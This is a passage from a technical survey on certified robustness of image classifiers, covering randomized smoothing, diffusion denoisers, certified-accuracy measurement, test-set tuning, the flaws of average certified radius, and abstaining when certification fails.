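The zeros appear because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius, about 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies. Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 makes it possible to certify at radius 1.5, but lowers clean accuracy from 83% to 47%.

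Classifiers can tolerate more noise in larger images. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels shrinks a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, but the content is usually still recognisable. ImageNet classifiers can therefore use a larger σ than CIFAR-10 classifiers.

### Preparing the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy images, which ordinary training does not prepare it to do. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.5. A network trained without noise reached 8.4% accuracy at radius 0, worse than guessing among ten classes. Training on noisy images raised this to 63.4%.

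Cohen and colleagues used this simple remedy, called noise augmentation, which adds new Gaussian noise to each training image. It also makes the network itself less sensitive to changes in its input. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that training with σ = 0.5 lowered a 110-layer network's local Lipschitz constant from 235 to 19. The product of its layers' Lipschitz constants remained around ten billion, so a certificate based on that product would still be useless.

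Later training methods aim more directly at the vote:

- SmoothAdv searches for inputs that fool the smoothed classifier and trains the base classifier on noisy copies of them.
- MACER adds the certified radius to the training objective and maximises it.
- Consistency training penalises the network when its answers differ between noisy copies of the same image.

Another approach is to put a denoiser in front of a classifier pretrained on clean images, without retraining the classifier. The denoiser removes most of the noise from each copy, and the classifier then labels the result. The theorem still applies because f can be the denoiser and classifier together.

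The best denoisers for this purpose are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. A diffusion model has learned to estimate the noise in an image at many noise levels. For smoothing, it takes the level that matches σ, estimates the noise once and subtracts it. Running all the usual steps would be slower and would let errors accumulate. If the real noise is σe and the model's estimate is σê, the classifier receives

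x + σ(e − ê),

which is the original image plus σ times the estimation error. This error can push images away from those on which the classifier was trained. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, deal with it by fine-tuning the classifier on difficult cases. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the denoised result.

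They compare their method with published CIFAR-10 results, which give these certified accuracies:

| Preparation | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| MACER | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Consistency | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, pretrained classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
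| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on difficult noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Figures in the same row can come from models with different σ. A pretrained classifier with a denoiser does about as well as noise augmentation, although the classifier was never trained on noise. Fine-tuning improves the results much more, and the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues leads at the two larger radii, although they tested it on only 500 images. SmoothAdv is ahead at the smaller radii.

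A better pretrained classifier also helps. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), an 87-million-parameter vision transformer with a diffusion denoiser reached 57.0% at radius 0.5 without fine-tuning, compared with 45.2% for the 110-layer network in the table.

### Noise that depends on the input

The best σ differs between images, because one may keep a large majority under heavy noise while another is recognisable only under light noise. Choosing σ separately for each input could therefore help, but the theorem compares the votes at x and x′ for the same σ. If the rule that chooses σ gave x′ a different value, the certificate at x would not apply to x′.

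Sun and colleagues proved that σ can vary as long as it stays constant near the input being certified. If σ is the same everywhere within radius R_σ of x, and the ordinary certificate for that σ has radius R_c, the prediction at x is robust within the smaller of the two radii. They formalised their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, certifies R_σ with a second smoothed classifier, whose classes are the possible noise levels:

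1. Add noise with a fixed standard deviation, and let the first smoothed classifier choose σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.
2. Run CERTIFY on this choice, which gives R_σ.
3. Run CERTIFY on the image with the chosen σ, which gives the class and R_c.
4. Return the class and the smaller radius.

Each run of CERTIFY uses an error probability of α/2, so the total error probability is at most α. Halving the error probability per run has little effect on the radius. For 10,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5, the maximum radius falls from 1.60 to 1.59. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

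The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several noise levels in turn. Multiscale and Dual Randomized Smoothing used fine-tuning, but the models with a fixed σ did not.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
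| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Dual Randomized Smoothing does reasonably well at every radius, which no fixed σ does. But at each radius up to 1.25 in the table, the best fixed σ does better, so a developer who has already chosen one of these radii would gain nothing from the more complicated method.

### Using fewer samples

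Many images do not need 100,000 copies. *RRISE* (2026) describes several ways to save samples, such as giving easy images a smaller budget or reusing results from a related classifier. Another is to stop as soon as the result is clear. An ordinary confidence bound does not allow this because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and stopping when the samples happen to look favorable would raise the error probability above α. A *confidence sequence* is a set of bounds that hold for all sample sizes at once, so the certifier can stop at any time.

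In tests by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, a 2024 method of this kind reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 changed by at most half a percentage point.

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing goes further and replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It runs the network once, uses a linear approximation to estimate how noise would affect the scores, and converts the result into a simple probability distribution over classes, from which it draws its votes. On CIFAR-10 this took 0.7 seconds per image, and the reported certified accuracy was 81.1% at radius 0.5 with a network trained without noise.

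These figures are not certified accuracies for the smoothed classifier, because the confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. At radius 0 and σ = 0.5, for example, the approximation gave an accuracy of 85.4%, whereas real sampling with a network that had also trained without noise gave 8.4%. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also replaces the vote with a proxy that takes little computation, but its guarantee holds only on average over inputs.

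### Getting a larger radius from the same samples

Setting p_B to 1 − p_A discards information when several other classes split the remaining votes. If the top class gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 20%, the simpler formula gives no certificate, because 45% is less than half. The formula that uses both probabilities gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5.

Using it requires an upper bound for the runner-up, which could be any of the other classes. The standard solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides α equally among all classes. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound may fail with probability at most one in a million, which makes the bounds looser. Delattre and colleagues point out that some earlier work divided α by two instead, as if the runner-up were known in advance, and give a counterexample in which the resulting bounds fail too often.

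Grouping classes reduces the number of bounds. The first 100 copies show the likely winner and its main rivals, and all the remaining classes form one group. An upper bound on a group's total share is also an upper bound on the share of every class in it. Grouping usually leaves three to five bounds, even on ImageNet, and needs no extra runs of the network. In an ImageNet test, the simpler formula did well at small radii and the full Bonferroni correction did well at large ones, while grouping did well at both.

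*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends exact confidence bounds because approximate ones can overstate the radius when samples are few or vote shares are close to 0 or 1, and large radii require shares close to 1.

### Results on ImageNet

The table below gives certified accuracies on ImageNet. The first row uses 100,000 noisy copies per image and the others 10,000. The first and last rows use the best σ for each radius.

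| Method | Source | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | Sun and colleagues | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | Sun and colleagues | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
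| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on difficult noise | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The last row has the highest figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so differences of several points could be due to chance. Dual Randomized Smoothing helps less here than on CIFAR-10. A fixed σ of 0.5 beats it at every radius up to 1.5, and both Multiscale and a fixed σ of 1.0 beat it at 2.0.

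At radius 1, the denoiser with σ = 0.5 certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, whose certified accuracy is 22.4%. But LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error, and each takes one pass through a network with two billion parameters. A smoothed certificate in this comparison takes 10,000 passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million.

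## Measuring certified accuracy on a test set

A certificate covers a single input. To judge a whole network, developers measure its *certified accuracy* on a labelled test set. For n test inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, this is

Â = (1/n) · (number of inputs with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ) = 1),

where C(x) is 1 if the certifier succeeds at x for radius ε and 0 if it fails.

Developers usually care more about new inputs than about the test set. Mangal and colleagues therefore also define certified accuracy over a distribution D, the source from which unaltered inputs come. It is the probability that an input drawn from D passes both tests:

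A(D) = P(F(x) = F*(x) and C(x) = 1),

where F*(x) is the true label of x. Nobody can compute A(D) for a realistic source of images, but Â is an estimate of it.

Certified accuracy depends on the certifier as well as the network. Suppose the test set for the toy network consists of (1, 0.5) with label A and (0, 0) with label B. The network classifies both correctly, and both have a true ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. Three certifiers give these certified accuracies:

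| Certifier | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear relaxation | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Branch and bound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

### A lower bound on accuracy under attack

Mangal and colleagues prove that a network's certified accuracy, A(D), is a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. The attacker may know the network fully and change each input from D in any way by up to ε. The theorem assumes that the true label never changes within ε of an input from D.

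The proof follows one input x that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies:

1. The attacker replaces x with some x′ at a distance of at most ε.
2. The certifier is sound, so the network's prediction is the same at both points: F(x′) = F(x).
3. The network was right at x, so F(x) = F*(x).
4. The true label does not change within ε, so F*(x) = F*(x′).
5. Therefore F(x′) = F*(x′), and the network is also right at x′.

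The network classifies every input counted in A(D) correctly, whichever x′ the attacker chooses. The attacker may or may not succeed on the other inputs, so A(D) is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

The fourth step requires inputs with different labels to be more than 2ε apart. If two such inputs were closer, the point halfway between them would lie within ε of both and would need two labels. Mangal and colleagues consider this kind of separation a mild assumption, citing the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images with different labels. If the true label changes within ε for a small share q of inputs, the bound falls by at most q. With a certified accuracy of 65% and q = 2%, the accuracy under attack is at least 63%.

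For randomized smoothing, the second step fails with probability at most α for each input. This lowers the bound by at most α, or 0.1 percentage points when α = 0.001.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem gives a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over D. It does not guarantee that the prediction for any particular future input is correct or robust. The certifier may fail on that input, or the network may misclassify it.

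Networks trained with different methods also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) used six certified training methods to train networks on handwritten digits, then counted how many of the six networks could be certified on each of 10,000 test images. At ε = 0.1, all six could be certified on 9,743 images and none on 93. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 9,062 and 0. Some images seem to be hard for every method, and a user whose inputs resemble them gets much less protection than the average certified accuracy suggests.

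The guarantee can also stop holding when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a network has a certified accuracy of 70% on daytime photographs and 20% on night-time ones. If 90% of the test photographs are daytime ones, the overall certified accuracy is 65%. If half of the photographs in deployment are night-time ones, it drops to 45%, although neither the network nor the certifier has changed.

Changes such as different lighting can move an image much further than ε. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on images of digits with 15 kinds of corruption. Certified training gave much higher accuracy than ordinary training on some corruptions and much lower accuracy on others, including changes in brightness. A network's rank in certified accuracy poorly predicted its rank in accuracy on corrupted digits.

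### The gap between certificates and attacks

*True robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the network gives the correct class everywhere in the perturbation ball. It is usually impractical to compute, but Chiron and colleagues point out that two measurable quantities bracket it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, just as certificates and attacks bound the robust radius at a single input. All three accuracies must refer to the same network, test inputs, norm and radius.

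One of the networks in *CTBENCH* shows how to read the gap. Mao and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with MTL-IBP and tested it at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Its clean accuracy was 78.82%, its accuracy under attack 67.69% and its certified accuracy 64.41%. The 10,000 test images therefore fall into four groups:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 2,118 |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 1,113 |
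| Correct, with neither a successful attack nor a certificate | 328 |
| Correct and certified | 6,441 |

Robustness is uncertain only for the 328 images in the third group. For each, either a longer verification run would produce a certificate or a better attack would find an error, so the true robust accuracy on this test set lies between 64.41% and 67.69%.

Such ranges can settle some comparisons between networks. These are the ranges for five training methods in the same benchmark:

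| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99–56.10% | 35.28–35.48% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11–57.28% | 32.59–32.77% |
| SABR | 63.61–65.56% | 35.34–36.11% |
| STAPS | 64.21–66.09% | 35.11–35.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41–67.69% | 35.41–36.02% |

At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network is certainly more robust on these images than the IBP network, because its lower limit is above the IBP network's upper limit. The ranges for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP overlap, so the order of their certified accuracies may reflect how easy the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are. At 8/255, the only certain conclusion is that the CROWN-IBP network is less robust than the other four.

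### Sampling error

The certified accuracy on a test set differs from A(D) because the test set is a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sample of n independent inputs will overstate A(D) by t or more:

P(Â − A(D) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = √(ln 20 / (2n)).

With 95% confidence, A(D) is then above Â − t. This one-sided bound is appropriate because the danger is overstating robustness.

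| Test inputs | Allowance t, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 |
| 500 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 |

A certified accuracy of 65% on 10,000 images thus supports a claim of at least 63.8% over the distribution. The same result on 500 images supports only 59.5%. Small samples are common for randomized smoothing because each certificate takes many runs of the network. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate the method on 1% of ImageNet's validation set, or 500 images.

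Hoeffding's inequality is simple but conservative, because it has to hold for every possible value of A(D). When the measured certified accuracy is 65%, an exact binomial bound, the kind that smoothing uses for its vote counts, gives allowances of about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 images and 3.7 for 500.

Both calculations treat the network as fixed. Retraining the same configuration with a different random seed gives a different network, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports a standard deviation between seeds of up to 0.5 points. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three seeds and reported only the best result. At a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of three runs is on average about 0.4 points better than a typical run, which is as large as many reported improvements.

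### Why tuning on the test set voids the calculation

The sampling calculation assumes that the developer chose the network before seeing any test results. Many researchers in certified training instead try many settings, such as the learning rate or the weight of the IBP loss, and keep the network with the best test result. That network probably benefited from luck on this test set.

Suppose a developer trains 300 networks, all with a certified accuracy of exactly 64% over D. Each network's score on 10,000 test images varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If these variations were independent, the best of the 300 would score about 65.4% on average, and the allowance of 1.2 points would be too small more than half the time, instead of 5% of the time. In practice the effect is smaller because the networks fail on many of the same images, but the 95% confidence no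 longer holds.

A larger allowance can make the calculation valid if the developer lists all the settings in advance. For 300 networks, replacing ln 20 with ln(20 · 300) raises the allowance from 1.2 to 2.1 points. This does not work when the search uses earlier test results to choose the next settings, or when nobody knows how many settings other researchers have already tried on the same images. The reliable solution is to tune on separate validation data and use the test set once.

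### Trade-off curves instead of single results

Tuning also affects which method appears best. Researchers often compare their new method with published figures for older ones, even when the verifiers and time limits differ. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove these differences. They put eight training methods into one library, corrected errors in how earlier code normalised the data between layers, and tuned every method.

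Most of the older methods improved, and some of the newer ones lost much of their lead. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, the best method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 0.52 percentage points to 0.15. IBP's certified accuracy rose from the published 93.10% to 93.18% with the same settings in the new software, and then to 93.80% after tuning. Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of software and tuning depend on each other, so this split is only approximate.

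CTBENCH still reports one configuration per method. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that this makes comparisons arbitrary, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, the developers of MTL-IBP tuned for the sum of the two, and most researchers do not report what they tuned for. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead compare each method's *Pareto front*, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one kind of accuracy without losing on the other.

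They searched for these fronts automatically, starting with ten random trials. A statistical model then predicted both accuracies for untried settings, and the search tried the settings most likely to extend the front. Each search ran for 100 trials and was repeated with three seeds, giving 300 trials per benchmark for each method. Fully verifying every network would have taken too long, so they ranked the trials with IBP and CROWN and ran α,β-CROWN only on networks from the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

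The next table compares the single results from CTBENCH with one point from each new front. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: CTBENCH | CIFAR-10, 2/255: new front | TinyImageNet, 1/255: CTBENCH | TinyImageNet, 1/255: new front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
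| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Several older methods came closer to MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP fell from 7.3 to 3.6 points of certified accuracy and from 11.2 to 3.5 points of clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the gap between SABR and MTL-IBP shrank by more than half. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods had networks on the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP had the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy was highest.

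The newer methods still have an advantage at small radii. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy grew from 7.9 to 9.1 points. At small radii, SABR generally had the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy, so the choice between them depends on which the developer needs more.

The quick certifiers used to find these fronts sometimes predicted the results of full verification poorly. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33 among the networks on the front, so the search may have missed better ones. The search also trained each configuration only once. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others on both kinds of accuracy.

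Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos followed the field's custom of tuning on the test set. To measure how much this matters, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. Tuning on the test set gave better fronts for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new data. Part of the difference could arise because holding out images for validation can leave fewer for training.

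In the same study, fully verifying the MTL-IBP front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with the limit of 1,000 seconds per image, but 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. Certified accuracy was lower with the shorter limit, but most of the same configurations remained on the front. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be at least 250 seconds. A developer can therefore compare candidates with a short limit and use the long one only for the final figure. Cutting the number of trials did more harm, although 50 trials per seed were often enough for a good approximation.

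### Why average certified radius misleads

Papers on randomized smoothing often summarize the curve of certified accuracy against radius with one number, the *average certified radius*. This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with a radius of 0 for every misclassified input, and it equals the area under the curve.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. If a classifier always gives the same class, noise never changes its answer, so the vote across noisy copies of an input is always unanimous. On inputs where that class is correct, the certified radius therefore grows without bound as the number of noisy copies increases.

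Their example compares this constant classifier with a useful one on a test set with two equally common classes. The useful classifier is right on every input and always has a true vote share of 90%. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the averages are:

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice, although neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead. With 100,000 copies its average is about 1.9, while the useful classifier's can't exceed 1.28. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the useful one, which is the sensible ranking.

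Improvements on easy inputs raise the average certified radius far more than improvements on hard ones, because the radius rises steeply as the vote share approaches 100%. With σ = 1, raising the share from 99% to 99.9% increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. This adds as much to the average as raising another input's share from 0 to 76%. Raising a share from 10% to 49% adds nothing.

To test whether this bias explains published progress, Sun and colleagues changed ordinary noise augmentation so that it favoured easy images. They discarded hard training images, sampled easy ones more often and searched for noise that still fooled the network on them. The result was the highest average certified radius in their CIFAR-10 comparison. These are the figures for σ = 1, with certified accuracy in per cent:

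| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7 | 36.9 | 30.5 | 18.4 |
| Favouring easy images | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 20.6 |

The average rose by 58%, but the network's accuracy at radius 0 fell by almost ten percentage points. The gains at large radii are real and useful to a developer who needs those radii, but the average does not show the loss at radius 0. The average has also influenced research in the field. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that used customised models and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

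Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best σ for each radius. If the number of noisy copies may vary, they suggest publishing the distribution of vote shares over the test set, measured with many copies. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for other numbers of copies. One classifier is better than another for any number of copies if, at each vote share from 50% to 100%, more of its inputs reach that share.

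A constant classifier is also a useful baseline for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it reaches 10% at every radius, which is better than the 6.0% for noise augmentation at radius 2.

### Comparing figures across norms and radii

LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with AD-CERT's 65.08%, because the first figure is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and the second for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Neither perturbation ball contains the other. The ℓ2 ball includes a change of 36 brightness steps to a single colour value, while the ℓ∞ ball allows at most two steps per value. But the ℓ∞ ball lets all 3,072 values change by two steps at once, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.43, about three times the ℓ2 radius.

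Converting a certificate between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms gives a radius too small to be useful. An ℓ2 certificate at radius r implies an ℓ∞ certificate at r divided by the square root of the number of input dimensions. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 implies an ℓ2 certificate at only 2/255.

Within one norm, certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. If network A has a higher certified accuracy at a large radius than network B has at a smaller one, A is therefore ahead at both radii. Usually, though, the higher figure is the one at the smaller radius, and the two figures then do not show which network is better. The ranking can also change with the radius. For example, LipNeXt without generated images was ahead of AOL at 36/255 but behind it at 108/255.

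A correct table can also look impossible when it reports certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at different radii. Chiron and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 55.89% for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but an accuracy under attack of 47.45%. The certificates are for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, whereas the attacks can use perturbations of up to 0.5. The two figures are consistent, but together they do not bound the true robust accuracy from both sides at either radius.

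### What to report

A reader can interpret and check a certified accuracy if the developer reports the following along with it:

- The norm, and the scale of the input numbers. A radius of 0.1 means something different for pixels from 0 to 1 than for pixels that the software has rescaled.
- The radius, or several radii. A system that will abstain on uncertified inputs also needs the figure at 2ε, because an attacker may have moved an input by ε before the certifier receives it.
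- The certifier and its version.
- The time limit per input, the hardware, and the number of inputs that reached the limit.
- The number of test inputs and how the developer chose them. Leaving out inputs that the network misclassifies would inflate the result.
- For randomized smoothing, the error probability α, the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies.
- The clean accuracy of the same classifier. For smoothing, this means the smoothed classifier and not the network inside it.
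- The data used for tuning, the number of configurations tried, and whether the figure is an average over several training runs or the best of them.

For the MTL-IBP network, such a statement could read, "On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with pixels from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the network had 78.82% clean accuracy, 64.41% certified accuracy and 67.69% accuracy under attack. The verifier was MN-BaB, with 1,000 seconds per image. The results come from one training run, with settings tuned on the test set." Because of that tuning, subtracting 1.2 points would not give a reliable 95% bound.

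## Abstaining when the certificate fails

A deployed classifier can use a certifier to decide whether to answer an input that an attacker may already have changed. The rule is to answer only when the certifier succeeds:

F⊥(x) = F(x) if C(x) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise.

C(x) is 1 if the certifier succeeds at x for radius ε. The symbol ⊥ means that the system abstains, and the operator can then reject the input or pass it to a person. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) proposed an early version of this rule to detect adversarial examples, and Mangal and colleagues state it in the form above.

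### The guarantee for each answer

If an attacker moved an input by at most ε, any class that F⊥ returns is the class that F would have returned for the original input. Let x be the original and x′ the input that the system receives. The proof takes four steps:

1. The attacker moved the input by at most ε, so ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
2. The system returned a class, so the certifier succeeded at x′. The certifier is sound, so F gives the same class everywhere within ε of x′.
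3. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies within ε of x′.
4. Therefore F(x) = F(x′).

The check runs on the received input x′, the only input the system has. The proof doesn't use the true label or assume anything about where inputs come from, so the guarantee is pointwise and also covers inputs that look nothing like the test set. For randomized smoothing, step 2 can fail with probability at most α each time the certifier runs.

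Step 3 needs care when the attacker's changes are not symmetric. Suppose an attacker can insert up to two words into a message but cannot delete any. The original is then the received message with up to two words removed, so the certifier must cover deletions. A certificate against further insertions would prove nothing about the original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls the set of possible originals the "inverse ball".

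A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original input. In an ImageNet test in the same paper, a smoothed classifier was certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 on 70.06% of images, but was both certified and correct on only 56.08%. A system that abstained whenever certification failed would therefore answer wrongly on 13.98% of unaltered images, or about one in five of those it answered.

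An abstention proves much less than an answer does, because it can mean that someone has attacked the input, that the original input lay close to a class boundary, or that the certifier was too loose. Wong and Kolter say their check has no false negatives, because it flags every adversarial example within ε. It also flags some ordinary inputs, and how many depends on training. For handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, their method could not certify any image that an ordinarily trained network classified correctly, so a system built on that network would never give a correct answer. With certified training, the network was correct and certified on 94.18% of the test images.

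Replacing the certifier with an attack would lose the guarantee, because the attack can miss points with another class, and x might be one of them. A marginal guarantee, which holds only on average over inputs, is also weaker. For example, the fast proxy in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* may accept changed answers on up to 5% of future inputs on average, and these could all be images of one kind.

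### Gains and costs under attack

Let A(r) be the certified accuracy at radius r, so that A(0) is the clean accuracy. Suppose that an attacker can change every input by up to ε and that no such change alters the true label. A system that never abstains is then correct on at least a share A(ε) of inputs and wrong on at most 1 − A(ε).

If the network abstains whenever the certificate fails, its rate of wrong answers cannot exceed its clean error rate, 1 − A(0). Every answer it gives matches its answer on the original input, so an answer can be wrong only if the network misclassifies that input.

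The attacker can still force the system to abstain on inputs that it would have answered correctly. The system is guaranteed to answer correctly under attack only on inputs where the network is correct and the certifier succeeds at radius 2ε. If the attacker moves such an input x to a point x′ at most ε away, every point within ε of x′ is within 2ε of x by the triangle inequality. The prediction is therefore constant throughout the ball of radius ε around x′ that the certifier checks.

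| Under attacks of size up to ε | Always answering | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | at most 1 − A(ε) | at most 1 − A(0) |
| Correct answers | at least A(ε) | at least A(2ε) |

The toy network shows what happens when the 2ε condition holds and when it fails. In the ℓ2 norm its Lipschitz constant is 2, and the input (1, 0.5) has a margin of 1 and a certified radius of 0.5. At ε = 0.2, 2ε is 0.4, which is below 0.5. An attacker can lower the margin to no less than 0.6, which leaves a certified radius of at least 0.3. This is still above ε, so no attack forces an abstention. At ε = 0.3, 2ε is 0.6, which exceeds 0.5, and an attacker can move the input to (0.7, 0.5). The network still predicts A, but the margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.2, which is below ε, so the system abstains.

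A better certifier would not help at (0.7, 0.5), because the network predicts B at (0.49, 0.5), 0.21 away. The system cannot determine whether the attacker started from (1, 0.5) or (0.49, 0.5), and the network assigns those inputs different classes.

Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, argue that this makes every such defence over-cautious, including those with complete certifiers. The check treats every point in the ball as a possible original, although a camera would not produce most of the points near a photograph. If inputs like (0.49, 0.5) never occur, answering A at (0.7, 0.5) would have been safe. Their experiments showed that attackers can exploit this caution in leading certified defences, using changes no larger than ε to make the system reject inputs it could have classified correctly.

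An attacker can also turn an abstention into a wrong answer. Wong and Kolter found that misclassified images tend to lie closer to a class boundary than correctly classified ones, so the check catches some mistakes when there is no attack. Suppose the true label of (0.4, 0) is A. The toy network predicts B with a margin of 0.2, which gives a certified radius of 0.1, so the system abstains at ε = 0.2. An attacker can move the input to (0.2, 0), where the margin for B is 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.3, and the system then returns B. The bound on wrong answers under attack is therefore the full clean error rate, including errors that the check would catch without an attack.

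### The trade-off in published results

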